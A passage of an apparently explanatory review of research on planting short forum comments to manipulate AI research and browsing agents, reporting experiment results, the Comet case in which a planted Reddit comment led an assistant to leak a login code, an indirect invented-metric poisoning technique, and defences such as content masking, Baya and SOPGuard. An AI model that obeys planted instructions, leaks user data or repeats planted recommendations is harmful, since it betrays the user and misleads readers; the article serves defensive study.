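Co-STORM cited the page every time even when the comment was only 8 words long, but it seldom named the company. The researchers think such a short comment gives the model too little to base a recommendation on. Beyond about 20 words, extra length made no consistent difference. An attacker therefore gains little from a long comment, and moderators can more easily overlook a short one.

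The smaller variations in the table are probably noise. OmniThink's rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests only eight exposed runs for each length. In the main experiment, which also used passages of about 13 words on this topic, Co-STORM named the company in 41% of exposed runs, compared with 72% here. Those percentages match 7 of 17 runs and 13 of 18, so the gap could be due to chance or to small differences in wording.

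### Topics that resisted

With one altered page, mention rates given exposure varied widely by topic. For alternatives to AAA roadside assistance in Minneapolis, they were 67% for Co-STORM, 100% for STORM and 45% for OmniThink. For brunch in Detroit they were 89%, 70% and 30%, and for dating apps for divorced men over 50 they were 73%, 82% and 40%. Most topics had only 11 questions, so a single run could change a rate by nine points or more.

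Questions about which cryptocurrency to buy were much harder to influence. The rates were 30% for Co-STORM, zero for STORM and 22% for OmniThink, although Co-STORM cited the altered page whenever it retrieved it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency than about an unknown towing company. The name they chose, BananaCoin, may also have contributed, because it sounds like a joke, whereas Sol Azteca and NorthStar Roadside could be real businesses. Even so, one Co-STORM report described BananaCoin as an appealing new option for managing inflation.

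The agents also rarely named the invented product when the question compared two specific vacuum cleaners, since such a question gives little reason to mention a third. Co-STORM named it in 14% of exposed runs and STORM in 18%.

The attack had almost no chance to work on two topics, supplements for building muscle and supplements for losing weight. Co-STORM and STORM never retrieved the altered pages for either. Because the choice of topics favoured forum threads, the average rates do not measure the risk for an ordinary question.

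### 460 questions about supplements

For their later simulation about supplements, Zhang and colleagues searched two years of post titles on subreddits such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides for posts by people deciding whether to take something. They kept posts about compounds with little or no good evidence behind them, including many peptides, and had GPT-4o-mini turn each post into a question for a research agent, which produced 460 questions.

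The experiments used only Co-STORM, with snippets. The planted text was about 15 words long and read like a comment from a user who had been disappointed by the compound and done better on another one, which didn't exist.

The agent received the text in 99 runs (21.5%) and cited the page in 97 of them. The invented compound appeared in 46 reports, or 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those from runs where the agent received the text. Once exposed, Co-STORM was about as easy to influence as in the main experiment. The overall rate was lower because the questions covered many different compounds, and fewer questions led to an altered page.

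In one example, the agent normally reported that 64% of a drug's reviewers had a positive experience and 19% didn't find it effective. After the attack, it kept both figures but added that some of the dissatisfied 19% had switched to the invented compound for better energy and recovery. The planted comment had nothing to do with those reviews, but the agent attached it to a real statistic, which made one stranger's claim look like a pattern among patients.

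The exposure rate was 21.5%, compared with almost none for muscle and weight-loss supplements. Health authorities publish much less about obscure peptides than about weight loss, so a forum thread has a better chance of ranking well. The questions also came from Reddit posts, so a search for one may have turned up the post it was based on. A person who has never visited these forums might phrase the question differently and get fewer Reddit results.

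### Commercial agents and newer models

OpenAI and Google run the searches for their research agents on their own servers, where GeoStorm can't intercept them, so the researchers didn't attack those agents. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the opening claim of 404 Media's article, that such short texts are often enough to manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on research and search agents and found none that tested a poisoned page from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. Only three of the 34 assumed an attacker who edits or adds to someone else's page.

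GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the three open systems' reports in the Cornell study, is a small model from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on those systems with a newer one. Luo and Chen, a different team from the reviewers, ran the closest test of newer models in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026). They gave each of 12 models ten saved search results and asked for five recommendations. In one version, they added a paragraph promoting an invented brand to each of the top three pages and left everything else unchanged, much as a commenter would. Each model received 75 product questions, mostly in the style of a Chinese shopper.

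The invented brand appeared in 25% of answers on average, but the rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 never recommended it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7% of answers, Claude Opus 4.7 in 61% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68%. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer. Since the model always received the planted text, these rates are comparable to the 42 to 62% mention rate that the Cornell researchers found when a model was exposed to three altered snippets. But the models in this test answered from a fixed set of pages, without the repeated searches of a deep-research agent.

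Luo and Chen also replaced the real brand in the top three pages with an invented one. A Reddit commenter can't do this, but the results help explain why the effect varies by topic. The models recommended the invented brand most often for local restaurants, with a rate of 87% in an English version about San Francisco. They recommended it least often for products such as phones, where they already agreed on the leading brands. Models' existing knowledge of Bitcoin and Ethereum could also explain the Cornell results for cryptocurrency. When the researchers altered only one page, it had little effect on the six open models they tested unless it was the top search result, and even then the models recommended the invented brand in only 2 to 27% of cases.

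Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models as agents that could search more than once, using 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. An attack counted as successful only if the agent endorsed the attacker's product rather than merely mentioning it. When the planted claim was in the snippet of the top result but not on the page itself, the attack succeeded in 1.2% of cases on average. This may not contradict the Cornell results, because these agents usually also received the page's text, which didn't support the claim, while STORM and similar systems often have only the snippet.

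Attacks succeeded far more often when the top three results all came from the attacker. The success rate averaged 24.8% when the results appeared to agree independently and 37.2% when they also cited one another. Chen and colleagues found that additional sources helped only if they differed from each other. Pasting the same comment into several threads might therefore achieve less than writing a new one for each, though the researchers didn't test forum comments.

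These two studies rank the same models very differently. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable of 13 models in the search-agent test, where 31.4% of attacks on it succeeded, but the most resistant of 12 when Luo and Chen replaced brand names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's product in the first test but recommended the invented brand in half the cases in the second. A model's resistance seems to depend heavily on the question, the form of the planted text and the software around the model, so no single score can predict how it would handle a Reddit comment.

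*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) uses planted pages, about half of them altered copies of real ones. According to the review by Luo and colleagues, the ten agents tested were worse at recognising suspicious evidence when several planted pages supported each other.

The reviewers also ran their own experiment, which shows how much the results depend on the outcome measured. They built an offline collection of web pages about invented products in 20 categories and had three models from 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, research which one to buy. Three planted pages claimed that the third-best product was the best. The agents read these pages in every run and cited them in nearly every report, but they never made the product their top pick when there was plenty of other coverage, and did so in 6% of runs when there was little.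 With a direct instruction to AI assistants added, the rates were 5% with plenty of other coverage and 1% with little.

A less direct approach worked better. One planted page was a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but added an invented performance measure that it claimed most reviewers overlooked. The guide didn't mention the attacker's product, but two other planted pages reported that the product scored best on the new measure. Agents often searched for the measure by name, and they made the product their top pick in 16% of runs when there was plenty of other coverage and 28% when there was little. A forum comment could easily introduce such a measure, but each planted page was on its own new website, so it isn't known whether comments in existing threads would work as well.

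## Tests of defences on pages that strangers can write

Browsers decide what to trust by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Reddit's menus, search box and comments all share one origin, so a rule that allows or blocks content by origin must treat a stranger's comment the same as Reddit's own buttons. According to *Prismata*, such rules are too coarse for AI agents because sites that people generally trust also display strangers' text, and because a hijacked agent can send data to an attacker without leaving the site, through features such as reviews or direct messages.

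### Chrome's limits on an agent's reach

Google's published design for the agent in Chrome still relies partly on origins. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that receives no web content. For each task, it sorts origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from any other origin, the model doesn't receive the frame's contents. Google's first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act. This may be why Chrome with Gemini still gave its agent access to framed pages when Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined it in early 2026.

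Summarising a Reddit thread requires access to Reddit's origin, which exposes the agent to any comment planted in the thread. The origin rules can still limit the damage. The Comet attack needed Perplexity's account page and Gmail, which are irrelevant to summarising a thread. But an attack that copied the user's private Reddit messages into a public reply would stay within Reddit's origin.

Chrome has other layers for such cases. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, so text on the page can't influence it directly. It should be able to tell that posting a reply isn't part of writing a summary. If the user did ask for a reply, the check is harder, and Parker doesn't specify whether the metadata includes the reply's wording. Chrome also tries to get the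 user's permission before the agent sends a message or buys something, and a classifier checks every page for prompt injection. Google Cloud has since described the critic and the origin limits as core parts of Chrome's auto browse feature, so Google seems to have kept the basic design.

A false restaurant recommendation would probably get past all these layers, because it contains no instruction to detect and the agent that repeats it takes no action for the critic to veto.

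Google tests Chrome's agent against the kind of text a forum user could write. Its automated attacks are variations that language models produce from security researchers' examples. The tests prioritise attacks through advertisements and user-generated content on social media. Google uses the attack success rates to judge product changes, but Parker doesn't report the rates, so outsiders can't tell how often a planted comment still works.

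### Brave's four recommendations

Two of Chrome's layers match advice that Chaikin and Sahib gave when they disclosed the Comet attack. They recommended four measures:

1. The browser should keep the user's instructions apart from the page's contents when it sends both to the model, and should always treat the contents as untrusted.
2. Something independent of the model should check each proposed action against the user's request.
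3. The user should have to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email, immediately before they happen.
4. The browser should isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that nobody ends up in the more powerful mode by accident.

Chaikin and Sahib say these measures could have prevented the attack, but report no tests of them. The first is the weakest on its own, because labelling text as untrusted doesn't stop a model from obeying it, as the experiments on role confusion show. The fourth would have protected the Comet user most reliably, because a summary button without access to Gmail can't leak a login code from it, however convincing the planted comment is. It wouldn't protect someone who deliberately gives an agent a task involving both a forum and an email account.

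### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

Untrusted Content Masking, the defence developed by Nikolić and colleagues, draws the boundary inside the page. It works in four steps:

1. The site's owner, or a labelling program, marks the parts of the page that the owner can't vouch for.
2. Before the agent sees the page, the browser software replaces each marked part with a placeholder that has an identifier and, where possible, a description such as "user comment".
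3. If the agent needs information from a placeholder, it sends a question to a separate "quarantined" model and specifies the form of the answer. The answer can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list of at most ten options.
4. The quarantined model reads the hidden text and answers. The software passes the answer on only if it has the requested form.

A planted instruction may take control of the quarantined model, but that model can return only values such as "true" or "4", so the agent never receives a sentence it could follow as an instruction. The agent can ask at most five questions about each placeholder.

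To test this, Nikolić and colleagues used the 12 attack goals for GitLab from *WASP*. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team strengthened them. The user's request now required the agent to read the issue containing the planted text, the issue's title matched its contents, and a language model revised the wording over up to five rounds. These attacks succeeded in 17% of cases against an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, in 8% when the agent's prompt contained a warning, and in none with masking.

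If the labels are correct, the agent never receives the attacker's text, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The researchers also tested what happens when one label is wrong by leaving the issue description unmasked, and 6% of attacks succeeded. That is about the same as with the warning alone, since each of these rates has a margin of error of 5 to 8 percentage points.

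On ten websites the researchers had built, including one forum, the agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking multiplied the median cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and type of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to look at.

A later test by another group was less favourable. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the masking agent on GitLab. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed 75.3% of its tasks and took about 469 seconds per task. Undefended agents took 60 to 87 seconds per task across four sites, so the defence may increase waiting time much more than it increases financial cost.

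### Finding the user-written parts of Reddit

Reddit doesn't mark comments for masking, so Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a language model could mark them. To avoid exposing the model to any planted text, they replaced all the words on the page with a note of their length and removed identifying details from links and images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then saw only the page's structure, including names that developers give to page elements, such as "post-content". It wrote rules for finding the user-written parts, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels.

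They report an F1 score, which is 1 when the model finds every user-written part and marks nothing else:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

On Reddit, the model marked 99.3% of parts correctly, marked 0.7% by mistake and missed none, which gives an F1 of 0.997. It missed 5.8% on Booking.com, where F1 was 0.879, and 8.5% on GitLab, where F1 was 0.840. The researchers call Booking.com the hardest case because most of its element names are meaningless codes, but GitLab's F1 was lower.

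Reddit therefore looks easy to mask. Missing nothing matters more than the overall score, because a single unmasked comment can carry an attack. The percentages are based on kinds of element, such as usernames or comment bodies, rather than individual comments, and they apply to Reddit's page structure at the time of the test. If Reddit redesigns its pages, someone has to run the labelling again before the agent can rely on it.

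The researchers measured attacks on GitLab and labelling on Reddit, so there is no attack success rate for a masked Reddit thread.

### Why masking suits forums badly

Masking hides what others wrote, which is what people go to a forum to read. The agent could still count the comments in a thread, sort them by date or check whether a particular one mentions a refund, but it couldn't report what people say about a restaurant. The four kinds of GitLab task that agents gave up on all required free text, such as a contributor's name.

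Nikolić and colleagues get around this by letting the quarantined model return ordinary text, with the user's approval, after the agent declares a task unsolvable. The user sees the agent's question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer. On GitLab, this let the agents complete as many tasks as they did without masking. The method works well for a name or an email address, but for a Reddit thread of 1,000 words, the user would have to read the text they had asked the agent to read.

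Approval also protects against only one of the two attacks. A user is likely to notice an instruction to open a bank account page, but someone who has never been to Austin has no reason to reject a sentence praising a Mexican restaurant there.

An agent could avoid free text by asking the quarantined model about each comment separately, for instance whether it is positive about a given restaurant. The model keeps no memory between questions, so text planted in one comment can't affect its answers about the others. One false comment among 40 would count as one opinion in 40. In the Cornell experiments, by contrast, a passage that made up less than 1% of the retrieved text got an invented business into about half of the Co-STORM reports exposed to it. But the agent has to supply the names it asks about, so it would miss any restaurant it couldn't already name, whether invented or real.

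Some false answers can also lead to wrong actions. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks the quarantined model about each project in turn and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's project makes the model answer yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. Nothing blocks the answer because it has the right form. The researchers looked for such attacks by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's answers. Most of the attacks they found only wasted the agent's time, but two threatened security. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

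### Plans written before the agent reads the page

Chow and colleagues' system, Baya, instead protects the agent by turning the user's request into a Python program before it opens the website. The program can use only a fixed list of operations for that site, such as fetching comments or posting a reply. Text from the page can fill in the program's variables or determine which of its existing options runs, but it can't add a step.

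If the program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times. An error message that quoted a comment would let an attacker reach the model that writes the program, so Baya passes that model only error messages that contain no website data.

Chow's group tested Baya with 48 *WASP* attacks on GitLab and 36 on Postmill, a forum program similar to Reddit. None succeeded. Against two undefended agents, on models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 16.2% and 25.5% of the attacks succeeded overall. These rates seem to conflict with the finding by Nikolić and colleagues that the original *WASP* attacks had stopped working. The two groups used different models and agents, and only Chow's group included the forum, so both findings could be correct.

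Baya handles free text better than masking does. To summarise a thread, the program can fetch the comments, give them to a model that has no tools, and return the result to the user without anyone having to approve the text first. A planted comment can still slant the summary, and Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of manipulation from their security goals. Baya also can't carry out a request whose steps are on the page, such as following the repair instructions in a forum post.

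Setting up the list of operations takes a lot of work. Postmill's own programming interface has 16 operations, which cover only a third of the benchmark's tasks and don't include voting or replying. The researchers wrote the missing ones by hand. An AI agent could explore the site and write them, but it might read planted text and write operations that do what the attacker wants, which Baya would trust. With the handwritten operations, Baya completed 77.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% for an undefended agent using the same operations. Baya took 327 seconds per task, and the undefended agent took 87.

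*Prismata* avoids this preparation by checking each page when the agent arrives. A model classifies every button, link and text box by whether the user's task requires it. The model is given only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a comment elsewhere on the page can't affect the result. If the task requires strangers' text, the agent may read it but not click on anything inside it. An agent asked to summarise a thread would be able to read the comments but not use the reply box.

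That fits forums well, but the published results provide little evidence about comments. The main tests used pop-ups that imitated advertisements, and the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. In a smaller test with *WASP* attacks, the undefended agent fell for only one of 42, so the defence had almost nothing to prevent. With no attack, the defence lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 29.9% to 26.6%.

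### Tracking where data came from

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built into the BrowserOS browser, doesn't try to keep planted text away from the agent. It checks what the agent writes. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the page's origin. When the agent produces something new from stored text, such as a summary or an average, the new text inherits the labels of everything that went into it. For a new text x made from a set J of stored items:

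O(x) = the union of O(j) for every item j in J

Before the agent types x into a page, SOPGuard checks whether O(x) contains any origin other than that page's. If it does, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user a pop-up that names the sites involved. The agent continues only if the user approves.

In the Comet attack, the login code would carry Gmail's label, so writing it in a Reddit reply would trigger the pop-up. SOPGuard should intervene even earlier, when the assistant types the user's email address into Perplexity's login page. That page's host name has an extra dot, which makes it a different origin from the account page where the assistant found the address.

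A slanted summary doesn't trigger SOPGuard, because the agent shows it to the user in the browser's side panel and doesn't write it on any site. If the user asks the agent to post the summary in the same thread, SOPGuard would allow the post, because the text is labelled as coming from Reddit and is going to Reddit. For the same reason, SOPGuard wouldn't stop an agent from copying a private Reddit message into a public Reddit comment, a weakness it shares with all address-based rules.

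In SOPBench, SOPGuard cut the leak rate to zero, from as high as 100% for some pairs of sites. It added 2.07 to 5.79% to the running time and made no statistically detectable difference to the number of tasks completed. The zero presumably counts every action paused for the user's approval as a prevented leak. Some users will click "Approve" without reading, especially if they often ask the agent to copy things between sites, because each legitimate copy triggers the same pop-up.

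The labels also have to be correct, and the agent assigns them itself by working out which stored items it used. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the agent's labels and those chosen by people, on a scale from 0 to 1. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955, while GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. Attaching every origin in the agent's history would be safe but would interrupt the user constantly.

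An attacker can try to exploit this step with a comment meant to persuade the agent that its reply is based only on the Reddit page. Comments that the researchers wrote by hand made almost no difference. Comments that a language model had repeatedly revised caused slightly more leaks but needed many more attempts. The researchers accept that a better attack may exist.

| Defence | Attacks in the main test | Success without the defence | Success with it | Did the planted text resemble a forum post? |
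|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Strengthened *WASP* attacks on GitLab | 17% | 0% | Partly: it was in issues |
| Baya | *WASP* attacks on GitLab and a copied forum | 16.2% and 25.5% | 0% | Yes |
| *Prismata* | Pop-ups on copied websites | 85.5% | 0.7% | No |
| SOPGuard | SOPBench, handwritten attack, Reddit-style pages only | 20 to 60%, depending on the model | 0% | Yes |

### Detectors on Reddit-style pages

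Another approach is to scan each page for planted instructions and keep the agent away from pages that contain them. Wang and colleagues tested five such detectors on 100 pages with planted text and 100 clean ones for each type of site. These are the results for Reddit:

| Detector | Planted pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0% | 27% |
| WARD | 1% | 32% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% |
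| BrowseSafe | 61% | 35% |
| DataSentinel | 69% | 27% |

WebSentinel, WARD and PromptArmor caught almost every attack, but they also flagged more than a quarter of the ordinary Reddit pages. If one thread in 1,000 contained an attack, WebSentinel would flag about 270 harmless threads for every attack it caught. A browser that blocked all of these threads would be of little use for reading Reddit, and if it only displayed warnings, people would learn to ignore them.

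These rates may not hold exactly on real threads. The clean pages came from the real web, while most of SOPBench's pages with planted text are generated imitations, so a detector might react to differences between real and generated pages as well as to the planted text. None of the five detectors checks for false recommendations.

### Attempts to keep false recommendations out of reports

Zhang and colleagues tested defences against slanted reports at three points: before the agent reads a source, while it processes the text, and after it has written the report.

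The simplest defence is to block user-generated sources, so that comments on those sites can't reach the agent. The researchers blocked the eight platforms in their count, including Reddit, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the lost pages, so the average number of addresses per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9.

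The reports seemed hardly any worse. A language model scored them from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues warn that neither measure is sensitive to the loss, because the quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes and the diversity measure doesn't fully capture how a personal anecdote differs from an official page.

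They still conclude that blocking degrades the reports. This is plausible, but their argument about the value of community advice supports it more than these numbers do. A better test would be to have people with real questions judge which report helped them more. The loss probably also varies by topic, since answers about dating apps depend on forums far more than answers about weight-loss supplements do. An average over 176 questions can hide that variation.

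Blocking by address is also too narrow, because it misses every site outside those eight platforms where anyone can post.

The researchers then looked for signs of manipulation in the text itself. Earlier attacks on retrieval systems often used strings of odd words chosen by an optimisation program. A filter can catch these strings by their high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The planted recommendations had lower perplexity than real comments, with average scores of 3.29 and 3.51 on GPT-2, because a language model had written them and people write less smoothly. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore delete genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

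Reversing the filter so that it flags more fluent text doesn't help much. Given a random planted snippet and a random real one, the best of the three methods tested would rate the planted one as more fluent about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker could also add a few typos to make the planted text less fluent.

A language model could instead judge each snippet before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only user-generated snippets would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every source would add 33 to 61%. They don't report how many planted comments the check would catch. The smaller increase, at least, seems acceptable. Accuracy is the bigger problem, since a sincere recommendation and a paid one can have the same wording.

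The last test compared reports that mentioned the invented business with clean reports on the same question. They were more alike than clean reports on related questions usually are. For Co-STORM, the similarity was 0.857, compared with 0.723 between clean reports on related questions. One extra sentence barely changes a long report, so a filter that looks for unusual reports won't flag it.

This comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than two on different ones. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline. Even a better baseline probably wouldn't make the method useful, since a defender who had a clean report could simply give it to the user. A narrower check, such as flagging any business that only one page mentions, might work better. It would also flag good restaurants that only one Reddit user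 has recommended, and nobody has tested it on planted comments.

### What platforms could mark

Reddit knows which parts of its pages come from users, so it could tell agents directly instead of leaving them to infer it. Nikolić and colleagues propose a standard attribute in a page's code that would mark this text. They compare it to Content Security Policy, which lets a site tell browsers which scripts to trust. They needed 15 to 30 rules per site to label Reddit, GitLab and Booking.com by hand. OpenAI already asks site owners to add descriptive tags that help the agent in ChatGPT Atlas use their pages, so it wouldn't be strange to ask them to tag user-written text too.

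A commenter couldn't remove the mark, because Reddit's own code would add it around the comment. But Reddit would have to keep the marks complete as its pages change, and they would protect only people whose agents act on them. Reddit could also withhold the text behind a spoiler tag until a reader clicks. That would have kept the Comet payload out of the page the assistant summarised, although the attacker could have posted it in plain view.

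Marks in the page wouldn't reach deep-research agents that receive only search snippets. The search engine would have to pass the marks on with the snippets, or the agent's developer could treat every snippet from Reddit as user-written, which would nearly always be right. The agent could then write that one anonymous commenter recommends Sol Azteca, instead of calling the restaurant highly recommended.
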